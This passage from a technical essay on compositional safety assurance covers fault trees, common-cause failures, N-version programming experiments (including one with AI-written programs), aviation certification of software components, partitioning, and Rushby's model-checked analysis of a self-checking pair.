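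Any violation of a safety hyperproperty appears in the beginnings of finitely many runs, and extending those runs or adding others cannot undo it. One such hyperproperty is "any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs". A violation needs two runs that disagree, and removing runs cannot create such a pair. Generalized noninterference, a liveness hyperproperty, requires certain runs to exist, so removing runs can break it and adding runs can restore it.

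This suggests that isolation would be easier to combine if the protected outputs had to depend only on earlier inputs from permitted sources. If every component meets this rule, and the permitted sources include only other protected outputs and permitted outside inputs, the step-by-step argument used for circular contracts shows that the whole system meets it too. The rule is strict enough to exclude McCullough's machines, because their displays may vary by chance. But a car's brakes have little need for randomness, so the rule may restrict their designer less than it would restrict someone building a machine that has to hide secrets behind random behaviour.

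### What a proof leaves open

Every theorem here applies only to specified properties and modelled behaviour, so no rule for combining contracts can show that a list of hazards is complete. For example, a proof that two heaters never overload their circuit does not show that the heaters are safe to touch.

A proof does not make its assumptions true. Abadi and Lamport stress that an assumption about the environment does not constrain it. A keyboard's designer may assume that users press one key at a time, but the keyboard cannot make them do so. Software tools can help engineers find the assumptions that a proof needs, but somebody still has to check whether they hold in practice.

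Security researchers have seen many proofs fail in this way. In *Security Science (SecSci)*, Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) describe communication protocols that expert committees examined for years and standardised as secure, but that others found ways to attack once they were in use. The weaknesses varied, but all involved details that the models had left out. In most cases the proof of security and the proof of insecurity were both logically sound, but they were about different things. Pavlovic and Seidel conclude that people should treat a security claim as a scientific theory, which lasts until somebody finds evidence against it.

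Safety engineers have an advantage over security engineers when the hazard is physical, such as a worn brake or a wet runway, because no attacker is deliberately looking for false assumptions. An assumption about friction may therefore stay true for longer than one about what an attacker can do.

A sound proof is useful even after an accident. Investigators know that the components' contracts together implied the system property that engineers proved, so either the modelled behaviour or some assumption did not match reality, or that property did not rule out the accident.

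Many safety requirements also allow accidents if they are rare. Abadi and Lamport point out that a limit on a system's average response time over all its possible runs is not a property of any single run. The same is true of a rule that fewer than one landing in ten million may end in an overrun. One overrun does not break the rule, and a list of all the runs in which an overrun could occur is not enough to check it, because the list does not include how probable those runs are.

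## Calculating system risk from component failure rates

An engineer checking a rule that fewer than one landing in ten million may end in an overrun needs a probability for the whole system. The available figures are usually for components, such as how often a sensor stops responding or a valve sticks. They do not cover accidents in which every component works as specified. But a component that fails to implement correct requirements can also make a system unsafe, as Bishop (2018) pointed out in the mailing-list thread *New paper on MISRA C*.

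### Fault trees

Engineers usually combine component failure rates in a fault tree, a method developed in the 1960s to reduce the risk of launching a Minuteman missile by accident. An analyst puts the hazard at the top and identifies the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the event above, and an OR gate joins events that could each cause it alone. The analyst breaks down each event in the same way until reaching events that have a calculable probability or cannot be analysed further.

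Suppose a chemical tank bursts if its pressure surges, its relief valve sticks and its automatic shutdown fails. The shutdown fails if its sensor, its controller or its cut-off valve fails. In any one surge, the relief valve sticks with probability 1 in 100, the sensor fails with probability 1 in 1,000, and the controller and cut-off valve each fail with probability 1 in 2,000. If the failures are independent, the OR gate gives

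1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0005)(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.002,

which is almost exactly the sum of the three probabilities. The AND gate multiplies this by the relief valve's 0.01, so about 1 surge in 50,000 bursts the tank.

Now suppose that the relief valve opens on an electrical signal from the same sensor. One sensor failure then disables both protections, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and about 1 surge in 1,000 bursts the tank. The risk is fifty times higher, although no component has become less reliable. A fault tree gives the correct risk only if the analyst knows about the shared sensor and puts its failure on both branches.

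An engineer can look for connections between hardware failures. Rushby (2011) says in *Composing Safe Systems* that random faults in separate components should be independent if the components have their own power supplies and locations, leaving aside causes such as intense radio energy that could affect more than one of them.

### Two channels and one missing number

Software does not wear out. Rushby explains in his 1994 survey that a faulty program fails every time a particular combination of inputs and internal state arises. Because those combinations arise unpredictably, a program can still have a failure rate.

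He sets three conditions for calculating an extremely low failure rate from the rates of software components. The components' own failure rates must be high enough to measure. The components must fail independently, or very nearly so. Their interactions must be simple enough for the engineer to work out the failure rate of the whole from the rates of the parts. Ordinary programs do not meet the third condition, because their parts share data freely and a failure in one can corrupt the others.

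A protection system with two separate channels, either of which can shut down a reactor, does have simple interactions. Suppose each channel fails to respond to 1 demand in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 demand in 100 million.

If 5% of each channel's failures strike both channels, the probability is instead

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million,

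plus a negligible amount for failures that coincide by chance. This is about 500 times worse. A laboratory testing either channel alone would measure 1 failure in 10,000 in both cases, because the missing fact concerns the pair and neither channel. All that the two rates establish is that the pair's failure probability lies between zero, if the channels never fail on the same demand, and 1 in 10,000, if they always do. It is therefore emergent by Reich's definition.

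Adding a third channel may not help. If failures were independent, all three channels would fail together on only 1 demand in a trillion, but if the common cause also disables the third channel, the system still fails on 5 demands in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams each independently write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If different programmers make different mistakes, the versions should rarely fail together.

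John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write programs from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Programs that passed 200 random tests entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

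Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127 cases in which two or more programs failed.

To check whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson calculated

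z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

Here n is the number of cases, K is the number in which two or more programs failed, and P is the probability that two or more fail in a single case if failures are independent. P equals 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one does. If failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 only about 1% of the time, but its actual value was 100.51.

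Some programmers made the same mistake when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. They checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means the points are in line. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In the preliminary analysis, each shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university does not explain the shared faults.

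Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no rigorous development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the task was too small. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 cases only screened programs that the students had already tested. Their programs had also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. More importantly, the six-program study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They cited a NASA-led study by David Eckhardt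 and others, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion. John Kelly, one of their critics, had taken part in that study.

Knight and Leveson's reply makes a convincing case that the programs did not fail independently, but voting was still useful. The reply reports that an average program failed about 700 times per million cases, while an average group of three, voting, failed about 40 times. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17. The published failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed about once per million cases, a reduction by a factor of more than 600. Knight and Leveson advised only against relying on the method in crucial systems whose reliability analysis had assumed independence.

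### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

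P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence would give only the squared mean. The two agree only when the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard.

Suppose every programmer handles 99.8% of demands correctly, but 5% of programmers mishandle the remaining 0.2%. An average program fails on 0.002 × 0.05, or 1 demand in 10,000. Two programs fail together on 0.002 × 0.05², or 5 demands in a million. These figures match those for the two channels with a 5% common cause, although the programmers have only the difficulty of the problem in common.

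In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, which uses assumed levels of difficulty for the inputs, 17 programs are needed to bring the probability of a wrong majority below 1 in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently. If most programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

A designer can try to make different demands hard for each channel, for instance by having one channel measure temperature and the other pressure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula for this case:

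P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the channels' failure probabilities, and the covariance measures the extent to which demands that are hard for A are also hard for B. If those demands tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails less often than it would if the channels failed independently. Finding the covariance requires studying both channels.

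### Programs written by AI models

Language models have made extra versions of a program easier to produce, which has revived interest in whether separately written versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents in three programming languages, using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

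Most of the errors came from one geometric test, which checked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Models from different companies made this mistake, in programs written in different languages.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all individual failures, and two sound programs can outvote it. Without that program, the average for individual programs would have been about 173. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times each on average, roughly as often as a typical faulty program did on its own.

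*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of programs that 12 mostly older or smaller models wrote for 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72% did. Having five programs vote raised the proportion of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

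Nogueira and colleagues assume that all tests are equally hard when they calculate how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Their results therefore don't separate shared misunderstandings from the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee describe. That distinction matters to someone trying to fix the programs, but less to someone relying on the vote, since the programs fail together either way. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not make the remaining failures independent.

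### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Testing the two reactor channels as a pair would give an engineer useful evidence of how often they fail together. If 5% of failures are common to both, a million demands should produce about five joint failures, so a run with none would be strong evidence against the 5% figure. But if the true rate of joint failure were 1 in 3 million demands, a million demands would still pass without one about 72% of the time, so a run with no joint failures cannot establish a rate of 1 in 100 million.

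Aviation is much more demanding. According to Knight and Leveson, US regulators in practice allow critical systems on airliners no more than one failure in a billion hours. Suppose an engineer starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another and then sees n hours without a failure. The probability that the system will survive another t hours is

n / (n + t).

This is 50% when t equals n, so demonstrating a typical time to failure of a billion hours takes the 114,000 years of failure-free testing mentioned earlier. Testing on a thousand identical rigs at once would still take 114 years.

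Rushby points out that engineers cannot assume redundant programs fail independently, so they have to measure the rate of joint failures. If two programs that each failed once in about 32,000 hours were independent, they would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then establish the joint rate by testing each program for 32,000 hours, which takes less than four years. Without independence, they would need a billion-hour test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, likewise conclude that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates this low for either ordinary or fault-tolerant software.

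Rushby adds that a practical amount of testing can confirm such a low rate only for someone who already believed it. Most of the confidence must therefore come from examining the design and the development process, and he knows of no objective way to turn that evidence into a failure rate.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby offer a partial solution when one channel is very simple. Their main example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system uses no software and does much less, so an assessor might reasonably believe that its design contains no dangerous fault.

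Instead of asking how often the simple channel fails, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and let q_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × q_B.

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The formula gives an upper bound because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. If A fails on a demand, that demand is probably a hard one, which would make an ordinary second channel more likely to fail, but a perfect channel handles hard demands too. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 (p_A) and the probability that B is imperfect is 1 in 100 (q_B), the probability that the system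 fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

In practice, assessors know neither number exactly, and the same discovery may change their view of both. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, an assessor has reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for mistakes that could defeat both channels, and use the approximate bound

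C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which matches a recommended limit on common-cause claims in Britain's civil nuclear industry. The example then gives 2 in 100,000. Cutting the probability that B is imperfect to 1 in 1,000 reduces this only to 1.1 in 100,000, because most of what remains is doubt about the requirements and anything else that the channels share.

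The estimate for B is also partly a matter of judgement. No feasible number of successful tests can show that B is perfect, so the assessor has to rely heavily on proofs and on the simplicity of the design. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

The bound covers only failures to act. A second channel can also shut the system down needlessly, and on an aircraft a monitor that disconnects a working flight-control system could create a hazard. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the risk of unnecessary activation separately before applying their method to aircraft.

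## Assuring aircraft components separately

An aircraft maker that buys a ready-made monitor or operating system would like to reuse the supplier's safety evidence. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only whole products such as airplanes and engines. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby explains that the agency has to consider how components behave together in a specific aircraft. Engineers can usually predict a system's behaviour from its parts. That is good enough for a laptop, which can occasionally freeze, but safety has to hold all the time. When it fails, investigators generally find that components interacted in a way nobody expected.

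### What regulators accept now

The FAA still gives final approval to whole products, but it also gives credit for evidence about components. It can authorise a company to make equipment to a published technical standard, although installing that equipment in an aircraft needs separate approval. Software sold on its own did not fit this arrangement. Honeywell's certification manager explained in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) that an operating system could not get an equipment authorisation because the FAA ties these to avionics functions and hardware.

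The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), guidance the agency still lists as active, describes how the developer of an operating system, software library or communication protocol can claim credit toward meeting the aviation software standard. For each of the standard's objectives, the developer claims full, partial or no credit, states the assumptions behind the claim, and lists what the company installing the software still has to do. For example, the developer might assume that the installer uses the same compiler with the same options. An installer who changes the compiler loses the credit for any objective that depended on that assumption.

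The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after approving a product or piece of equipment that contains the component. The next customer may be able to use the component without a new review of its data, but acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on another. The FAA expects that developers will mostly be unable to check how their design decisions affect the safety of the surrounding system. The installer does this instead, and also analyzes timing, memory use and the data that the component exchanges with other software.

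EASA, the European aviation regulator, is stricter about acceptance letters for software parts. It calls them "not feasible" under its system in *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018). A company can reuse old evidence in a new application, but it can claim formal credit only from an equipment authorisation.

The FAA may be moving in the same direction for computers that several aircraft functions share. Its 2013 guidance has a chapter on getting an acceptance letter for a component of such a computer. The proposed replacement, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, has no such chapter and offers formal credit through equipment authorisations. The FAA issued this draft on 4 May 2026 and took comments until 29 May, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair stations.

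Under the draft, a company can get an authorisation for the shared computer alone, or for the computer together with the programs running on it. The FAA warns that neither authorisation is enough to show that the equipment is technically adequate for a particular aircraft. The company seeking approval for the aircraft still has to show that it has installed the equipment within the equipment's "usage domain", which EASA defines as an exhaustive list of conditions that users must respect for the equipment to keep performing as its maker promised. The usage domain thus corresponds to the assumptions in a contract. Both regulators accept that a supplier can establish whether a component performs as promised under those conditions, but not whether that performance is enough to make an aircraft safe.

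### Unforeseen paths and unforeseen behaviour

Rushby divides unexpected interactions into two kinds. Components may affect each other along a path that nobody had considered, or a component may behave unexpectedly along a known path.

*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) uses Concorde's tyres as an example of an unforeseen path between components. Engineers knew that the tyres carried the aircraft's weight on the runway and gave off heat after the crew retracted the landing gear. They could derive requirements for strength, durability and shedding water from these connections. But fragments of a disintegrating tyre can also rupture the fuel tanks in the wing. Like the path from a shattered engine to the slats, this path appears in no description of the working aircraft. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere, so the supplier could not have determined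 whether the hazard existed by studying the tyre alone.

A faulty speed sensor is a simple example of unforeseen behaviour along a known path. The braking computer receives speeds from the sensor, as designed, but the speeds are wrong.

Engineers can close an unforeseen path without knowing what would have travelled along it, for instance by moving a fuel tank or by stopping one program from writing to another's memory. But the path from the speed sensor to the brakes has to stay open because the brakes need the sensor's signals. Engineers therefore have to check the signals that arrive, or establish what the sensor will send and design the brakes to cope with it.

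### From separate computers to shared ones

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each function, such as the autopilot or the braking system, an arrangement called a federated architecture. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system, but it could not use up that system's processing time or overwrite its memory. The separation also let suppliers develop much of the evidence for each function independently. It was expensive, though, because every function needed its own computers and spares in case one failed.

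Newer aircraft use integrated modular avionics, in which many functions run on the same computers and share a network. This saves equipment but creates new ways for one function to disrupt another. A cabin temperature program stuck in a loop could keep the processor from running the braking program, even though their designers intended no connection between the two.

Partitioning restores the separation between functions that share a computer. EASA requires "robust" partitioning to isolate functions about as well as separate computers would in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors. In a processor, a small program called a separation kernel controls which memory each application can use and when it can run. Suppose the kernel gives the braking program 30 milliseconds of every 100 and the temperature program 20. If the temperature program gets stuck, the kernel interrupts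 it after its 20 milliseconds, and the braking program starts on time.

Networks are harder to partition. A faulty computer may transmit constantly instead of taking turns, which engineers call babbling. Because a faulty computer can't be relied on to stop when instructed, Rushby says designers have to place extra components between each computer and the network to limit how often or when it can transmit. Those components can fail too, for example when radiation upsets their circuits. He describes their design as very demanding but now well understood, with products available off the shelf.

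Rushby gives two reasons why a supplier who has proved a program correct still needs partitioning. Another program on the same computer may be wrong, and a random hardware fault can make even a correct program misbehave. The partitioning mechanism therefore has to work without the cooperation of the components it separates, which may be faulty or even malicious, as Rushby points out in *Compositional Assurance*.

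Partitioning helps decomposition mainly because engineers can add a component without undoing what they have already established about the others. The FAA calls this "composability". In the example, 50 milliseconds of each cycle are free, and a company could assign them to a new program without repeating the braking program's timing tests. Without partitioning, it would have to test every program again alongside the new one. The drawback, as with the heaters' fixed limits, is that the braking program cannot use those 50 milliseconds when it needs them.

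Partitioning alone can guarantee only that information does not flow where it should not. Rushby illustrates this with a system that sends secret documents through a "sanitizer", which is meant to remove the secrets before anything reaches an unclassified computer. Partitioning ensures that no document can bypass the sanitizer, but someone still has to show that the sanitizer removes the secrets. Likewise, the kernel would deliver a landing speed of 7 metres per second to the braking program on time even if the aircraft's actual speed was 70 metres per second.

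Partitioning also works only inside the computers and networks. Rushby notes that failures can still spread through the aircraft itself, as they did from Concorde's tyres to its fuel tanks. Even two perfectly partitioned programs can interfere with each other if one moves the rudder while the other is trying to hold the aircraft straight.

### Checking what arrives

A monitor can defend against bad behaviour along a known path by watching a component and shutting it down or ignoring it when it does something unacceptable. Rushby says that monitors reduce the frequency or severity of failures but do not eliminate them. They typically turn a malfunction into a loss of function. Loss of function is preferable in an aircraft with several layers of backup, because backups cope much better with a component that has stopped than with one whose output is plausible but wrong.

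A monitor relies on assumptions of its own. Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went out of control on 12 May 1997. While the pilots were trying to recover, the instruments correctly indicated that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The fault-detection system treated this as implausible and reset a data connection, and the pilots lost all their instruments. Whoever chose the limit had in effect assumed that the aircraft would never roll that fast. That is true of nearly every flight, but it can fail when an aircraft is out of control, which is when pilots most need their instruments.

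The other defence is to state the assumptions and verify that the neighbouring components satisfy them, using the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier. Rushby warns that if two companies develop components for general sale without knowing about each other, one company's guarantees will match the other's assumptions only through luck or unusual foresight. He describes an alternative from Natarajan Shankar, in which the first company proves that its component works in an idealised environment. Anyone who later connects a second component has to show that it behaves as that environment does. The first company no longer has to know about the second, but it still has to choose a suitable environment. Rushby suggests designing the component first and then calculating the weakest assumptions under which it works.

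### What a component promises when it fails

*Modular Certification*, which Rushby revised in 2002, proposes that regulators could assess software components separately, examining each program for a given aircraft using only assumptions about the other programs on board. Rushby considers this feasible, but not more ambitious versions. The Concorde example convinces him that nobody can certify a component in isolation and then simply add it to a certified aircraft. He also rules out certifying control software separately from the thing it controls.

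Ordinary contracts are not enough for this. A verifier wants to show that components work correctly together, but a certifier also wants to know that nothing terrible happens when some of them are not working. The assumptions about a neighbouring component must therefore cover how it behaves after it fails. Rushby's example is the software for a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. This software normally uses data from the engine controller, but it must check that the data are recent and intact, and do something safe if they are not. It may still have to assume that the engine controller never lets the engine run out of control, even after a failure.

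Each component in the proposal has a normal guarantee and one or more abnormal guarantees, which describe what it will still do after various failures. Rushby argues that a component can meet a guarantee even after a failure because it usually has several parts. If the engine control software crashes, for instance, a mechanical backup might keep the engine under control or shut it down safely. This works only if partitioning stops the crashed software from disabling the backup or the neighbouring components.

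Certifiers would then have to establish three properties of each component for every combination of faults that its specification covers. "Safe function" means the component does its own job safely. For example, an engine controller always controls the engine safely. "True guarantees" means the component always delivers at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees to other components. "Controlled failure" means a fault in the component does not lead to a worse fault elsewhere.

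Controlled failure is meant to prevent what Rushby calls a domino effect. Suppose a sensor fault stops the engine controller from sending data. The reverser software responds safely by locking the reverser shut. But the engine controller requires regular confirmation that the reverser is available, and it shuts down the engine when the confirmation stops. The aircraft loses an engine because of a sensor fault, although each program's response to the other's failure seemed sensible.

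To exclude this, Rushby assigns levels to faults and guarantees. Level 0 is normal operation, and higher levels are worse. If a component's own faults are at level i, and all its neighbours deliver guarantees at level i or better, the component must also deliver a guarantee at level i or better. In the example, the missing data and the locked reverser might be at level 1 and the engine shutdown at level 2. The engine controller violates the rule because it went to level 2 while its own fault and its neighbour were both at level 1. If every component satisfied the rule, level 1 faults could not cause any component to go to level 2 because, as with the sound circular contracts, no component could be the first to do so.

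The rule affects how components should communicate. Rushby, following the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, argues that requiring an acknowledgement for every message makes a system less predictable, because a program that waits for one will stop working if its neighbour has failed and never replies. It is safer for the sender to leave its data in an agreed place and carry on, and for the receiver to be ready for old or missing data. Receivers commonly reset the value to zero after reading it, so that they can tell next time whether a new one has arrived.

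Rushby concedes that his approach is practical only if components do not depend on one another in strong or complicated ways. He suggests that this condition might help define Perrow's vague terms. A system could count as tightly coupled when controlled failure is hard to establish, and as complex when its components need too many assumptions about one another. The approach also lets assessors examine the engine controller and the reverser software separately, but they must still assess both in the context of the particular aircraft that will carry them.

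### Two controllers and a checker

A self-checking pair is a common way to turn unpredictable failures into detectable ones. Two identical computers, the controller and the monitor, perform the same calculation on the same sensor reading, and a checker compares the results. If they agree, the checker passes on the controller's result. If they differ, it raises a fault flag so that another part of the aircraft can take over. The obvious weakness is that both computers might fail at once and produce the same wrong answer, and Rushby wanted to know whether the design had any others.

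His model has a third part that engineers easily overlook, a distributor that copies the sensor reading to the two computers. Either computer can fail by giving any output except the right one for its input, and the distributor can fail by sending anything at all. For simplicity he assumes that the checker never fails. To define correctness, he adds an imaginary ideal computer that receives the true reading and never fails. The requirement is

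always (no fault flag ⇒ output of the pair = output of the ideal computer).

Rushby then used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible runs for one that violates a requirement. If it finds one, the engineer works out what went wrong, adds an assumption that excludes that run and searches again. Most model checkers need a specific calculation, but Rushby's let him leave it as an unknown function f, constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs.

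He found four counterexamples. To illustrate them, suppose the computers open a fuel valve when a tank holds less than 500 kilograms. The tank actually holds 600, so the valve should stay shut.

| What goes wrong | In the fuel example | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Both computers are faulty and give the same wrong output | Both receive 600 and answer "open" | When both computers are faulty, their outputs differ |
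| The distributor sends a wrong value to one computer, and the other is faulty | One receives 300 and correctly answers "open"; the other receives 600 but also answers "open" | When the inputs differ and at least one computer is faulty, the outputs differ |
| The distributor sends different values to two working computers, which happen to give the same output | They receive 300 and 400, and both correctly answer "open" | When the inputs differ and both computers work, the outputs differ |
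| The distributor sends the same wrong value to both | Both receive 300 and answer "open" | When both inputs are the same, they are correct |

The model checker then proved that the pair meets its requirement under these four assumptions. One can also check this by hand. If the inputs differ, the second and third assumptions in the table ensure that the outputs differ, so the flag goes up. If the inputs are the same, they are correct by the last assumption. In that case, if both computers work, they give the right answer. If one is faulty, it disagrees with the working one, and if both are faulty, the first assumption ensures that they disagree with each other.

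Rushby next considers how likely each assumption is to fail. He judges the first two counterexamples highly improbable because they need two faults at once, with matching outputs. The third needs only a faulty distributor, and even a distributor as simple as a solder joint between two wires can fail. A bad joint adds resistance and weakens the signal, and one computer may then read the weak voltage as 1 while the other reads it as 0.

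A small redesign removes the third counterexample by having each computer pass its input to the checker along with its output. The computers that received 300 and 400 are both working, so they report their inputs correctly, and the checker raises the flag because the inputs differ. The change also makes the second counterexample less likely but cannot rule it out, because a faulty computer might misreport its input. It does not prevent the fourth, because both computers would correctly report 300. Rushby considers the fourth unlikely as a random fault but possible as a design fault, and he singles it out as the one users of a self-checking pair need to worry about.

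The third counterexample also shows why it is useful to leave f unspecified. An engineer who had to supply a calculation might choose a simple one, such as adding 1 to the input. The working computers would then produce 301 and 401, the checker would detect the difference, and the analysis would not reveal the problem.

But f still matters when judging the assumptions. In the fuel example there are only two possible outputs, so if both computers receive 600 and both are faulty, both must output "open" and therefore agree. The first assumption is false whenever both fail together with the same input, and safety depends entirely on double faults being rare. Rushby's added reassurance that the wrong outputs would also have to match applies only to calculations with many possible results.

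Rushby based the earlier version of his analysis very loosely on the fuel computers of the Airbus A340-600, and he started without a distributor. The model gave both computers the same reading, and the only problem he found was that two faulty computers could agree. He found the problems with inputs after he modeled how the reading reached the computers. His model also did not cover the need for separate power supplies. The searches took a fraction of a second, but they could not find a fault in a part that nobody had put into the model.

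### Hazards and assumptions

Rushby describes finding hazards and finding assumptions as "two sides of the same coin". Each counterexample describes a hazard for anyone relying on the pair, such as "both inputs are the same and wrong". The matching assumption is that this situation does not occur. Rushby's model code lists the hazards rather than the assumptions, and the model checker ignores any run in which a hazard occurs.

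Logic makes the connection exact. Let S be the description of the self-checking pair, R its requirement, and H₁ to H₄ the four hazards. The model checker proved that

S ∧ ¬H₁ ∧ ¬H₂ ∧ ¬H₃ ∧ ¬H₄ ⇒ R.

This is equivalent to

S ∧ ¬R ⇒ H₁ ∨ H₂ ∨ H₃ ∨ H₄.

The first line means that the pair works if all four assumptions hold. The second means that if the pair delivers a wrong output without raising the flag, at least one of the four hazards has occurred. A proof that the assumptions are sufficient therefore also proves that the list of hazards is complete for that requirement and model. An engineer can put the four hazards under an OR gate in a fault tree and know that no branch is missing except those the model leaves out.

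Safety analysts usually look for hazards of the whole aircraft, while component designers look for the assumptions that their product needs. The equivalence means that designers can give their list of assumptions directly to the safety analysts as a list of things that must not happen. The analysts may decide that one of these is too improbable to matter, that another component already prevents it, or that the design has to change.

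### How far modular safety cases have spread

A safety case is a document that sets out claims about a system's safety, the evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. In *Architectural Considerations in the Certification of Modular Systems*, Bate and Kelly (2002) propose dividing the safety case for an aircraft's shared computers into separate arguments that correspond to the components. If a supplier changed one component, engineers would ideally have to revise only its argument and any that relied on it. For this to work, Bate and Kelly say, engineers must first establish properties such as segregation between components. Otherwise, a change to one program could undermine the argument for another without either argument showing the problem.

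Civil aviation uses several ideas from the modular safety case without adopting the whole approach. A usage domain records a component's assumptions, composability keeps earlier results valid when a company adds a program, and suppliers can earn credit that carries over to later aircraft. But EASA and the FAA organise this credit around the objectives of an industry standard, which set out what developers should do and document. Rushby points out that such standards specify the evidence developers must produce, while a safety case must also state the claims and argue for them. He thinks standards work well in conservative fields with long experience to build on, and that safety cases suit fields that change faster than committees can write standards, such as medical devices.

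The components that earn credit are also fairly modest. In *Modular Certification Research Activities*, slides from when the FAA was preparing its guidance on reusable software, Rushby remarks that the modules he has in mind may be bigger and more interdependent than those the guidance would cover. An operating system or a library provides services that many programs use in much the same way. An engine controller and the software for a thrust reverser have to respond to each other's failures, and the acceptance letters do not address in advance whether they will do so safely.

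Research has not filled this gap either. In a survey of reusable designs and arguments, which they call patterns, Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on decomposing system safety into local concerns and on how patterns improve claims about the safety of a whole system. The survey dates from 2019 and covers patterns, so it does not contradict the exact theorems about combining contracts. The self-checking pair is one such pattern. Rushby's analysis establishes when its output is either correct or flagged as faulty, but an aircraft designer still has to work out which of the aircraft's hazards that prevents and what should happen when an output is flagged in flight.

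## Experiments in dividing a vehicle's safety goals among its subsystems

Car makers also have to connect the guaranteed behavior of each component to the hazards of the whole vehicle. They usually start from the vehicle and follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Two research projects have studied how well a vehicle's safety goals can be divided among its subsystems. Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University divided the goals, then monitored them at both the vehicle and subsystem levels while the vehicle ran. A more recent project, CoCoSaFe, used computer-checked proofs to test whether the software in each subsystem meets its part of the safety goals.

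### From the vehicle to its parts

The first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) describes a concept phase before detailed design. Engineers define the function, analyse its hazards and assess the risks. This gives them safety goals for the vehicle, such as "the car does not leave its lane unless the driver steers it out". They then write a functional safety concept, which turns each goal into requirements and assigns those to parts of the design. The current edition dates from 2018, and a third is in draft.

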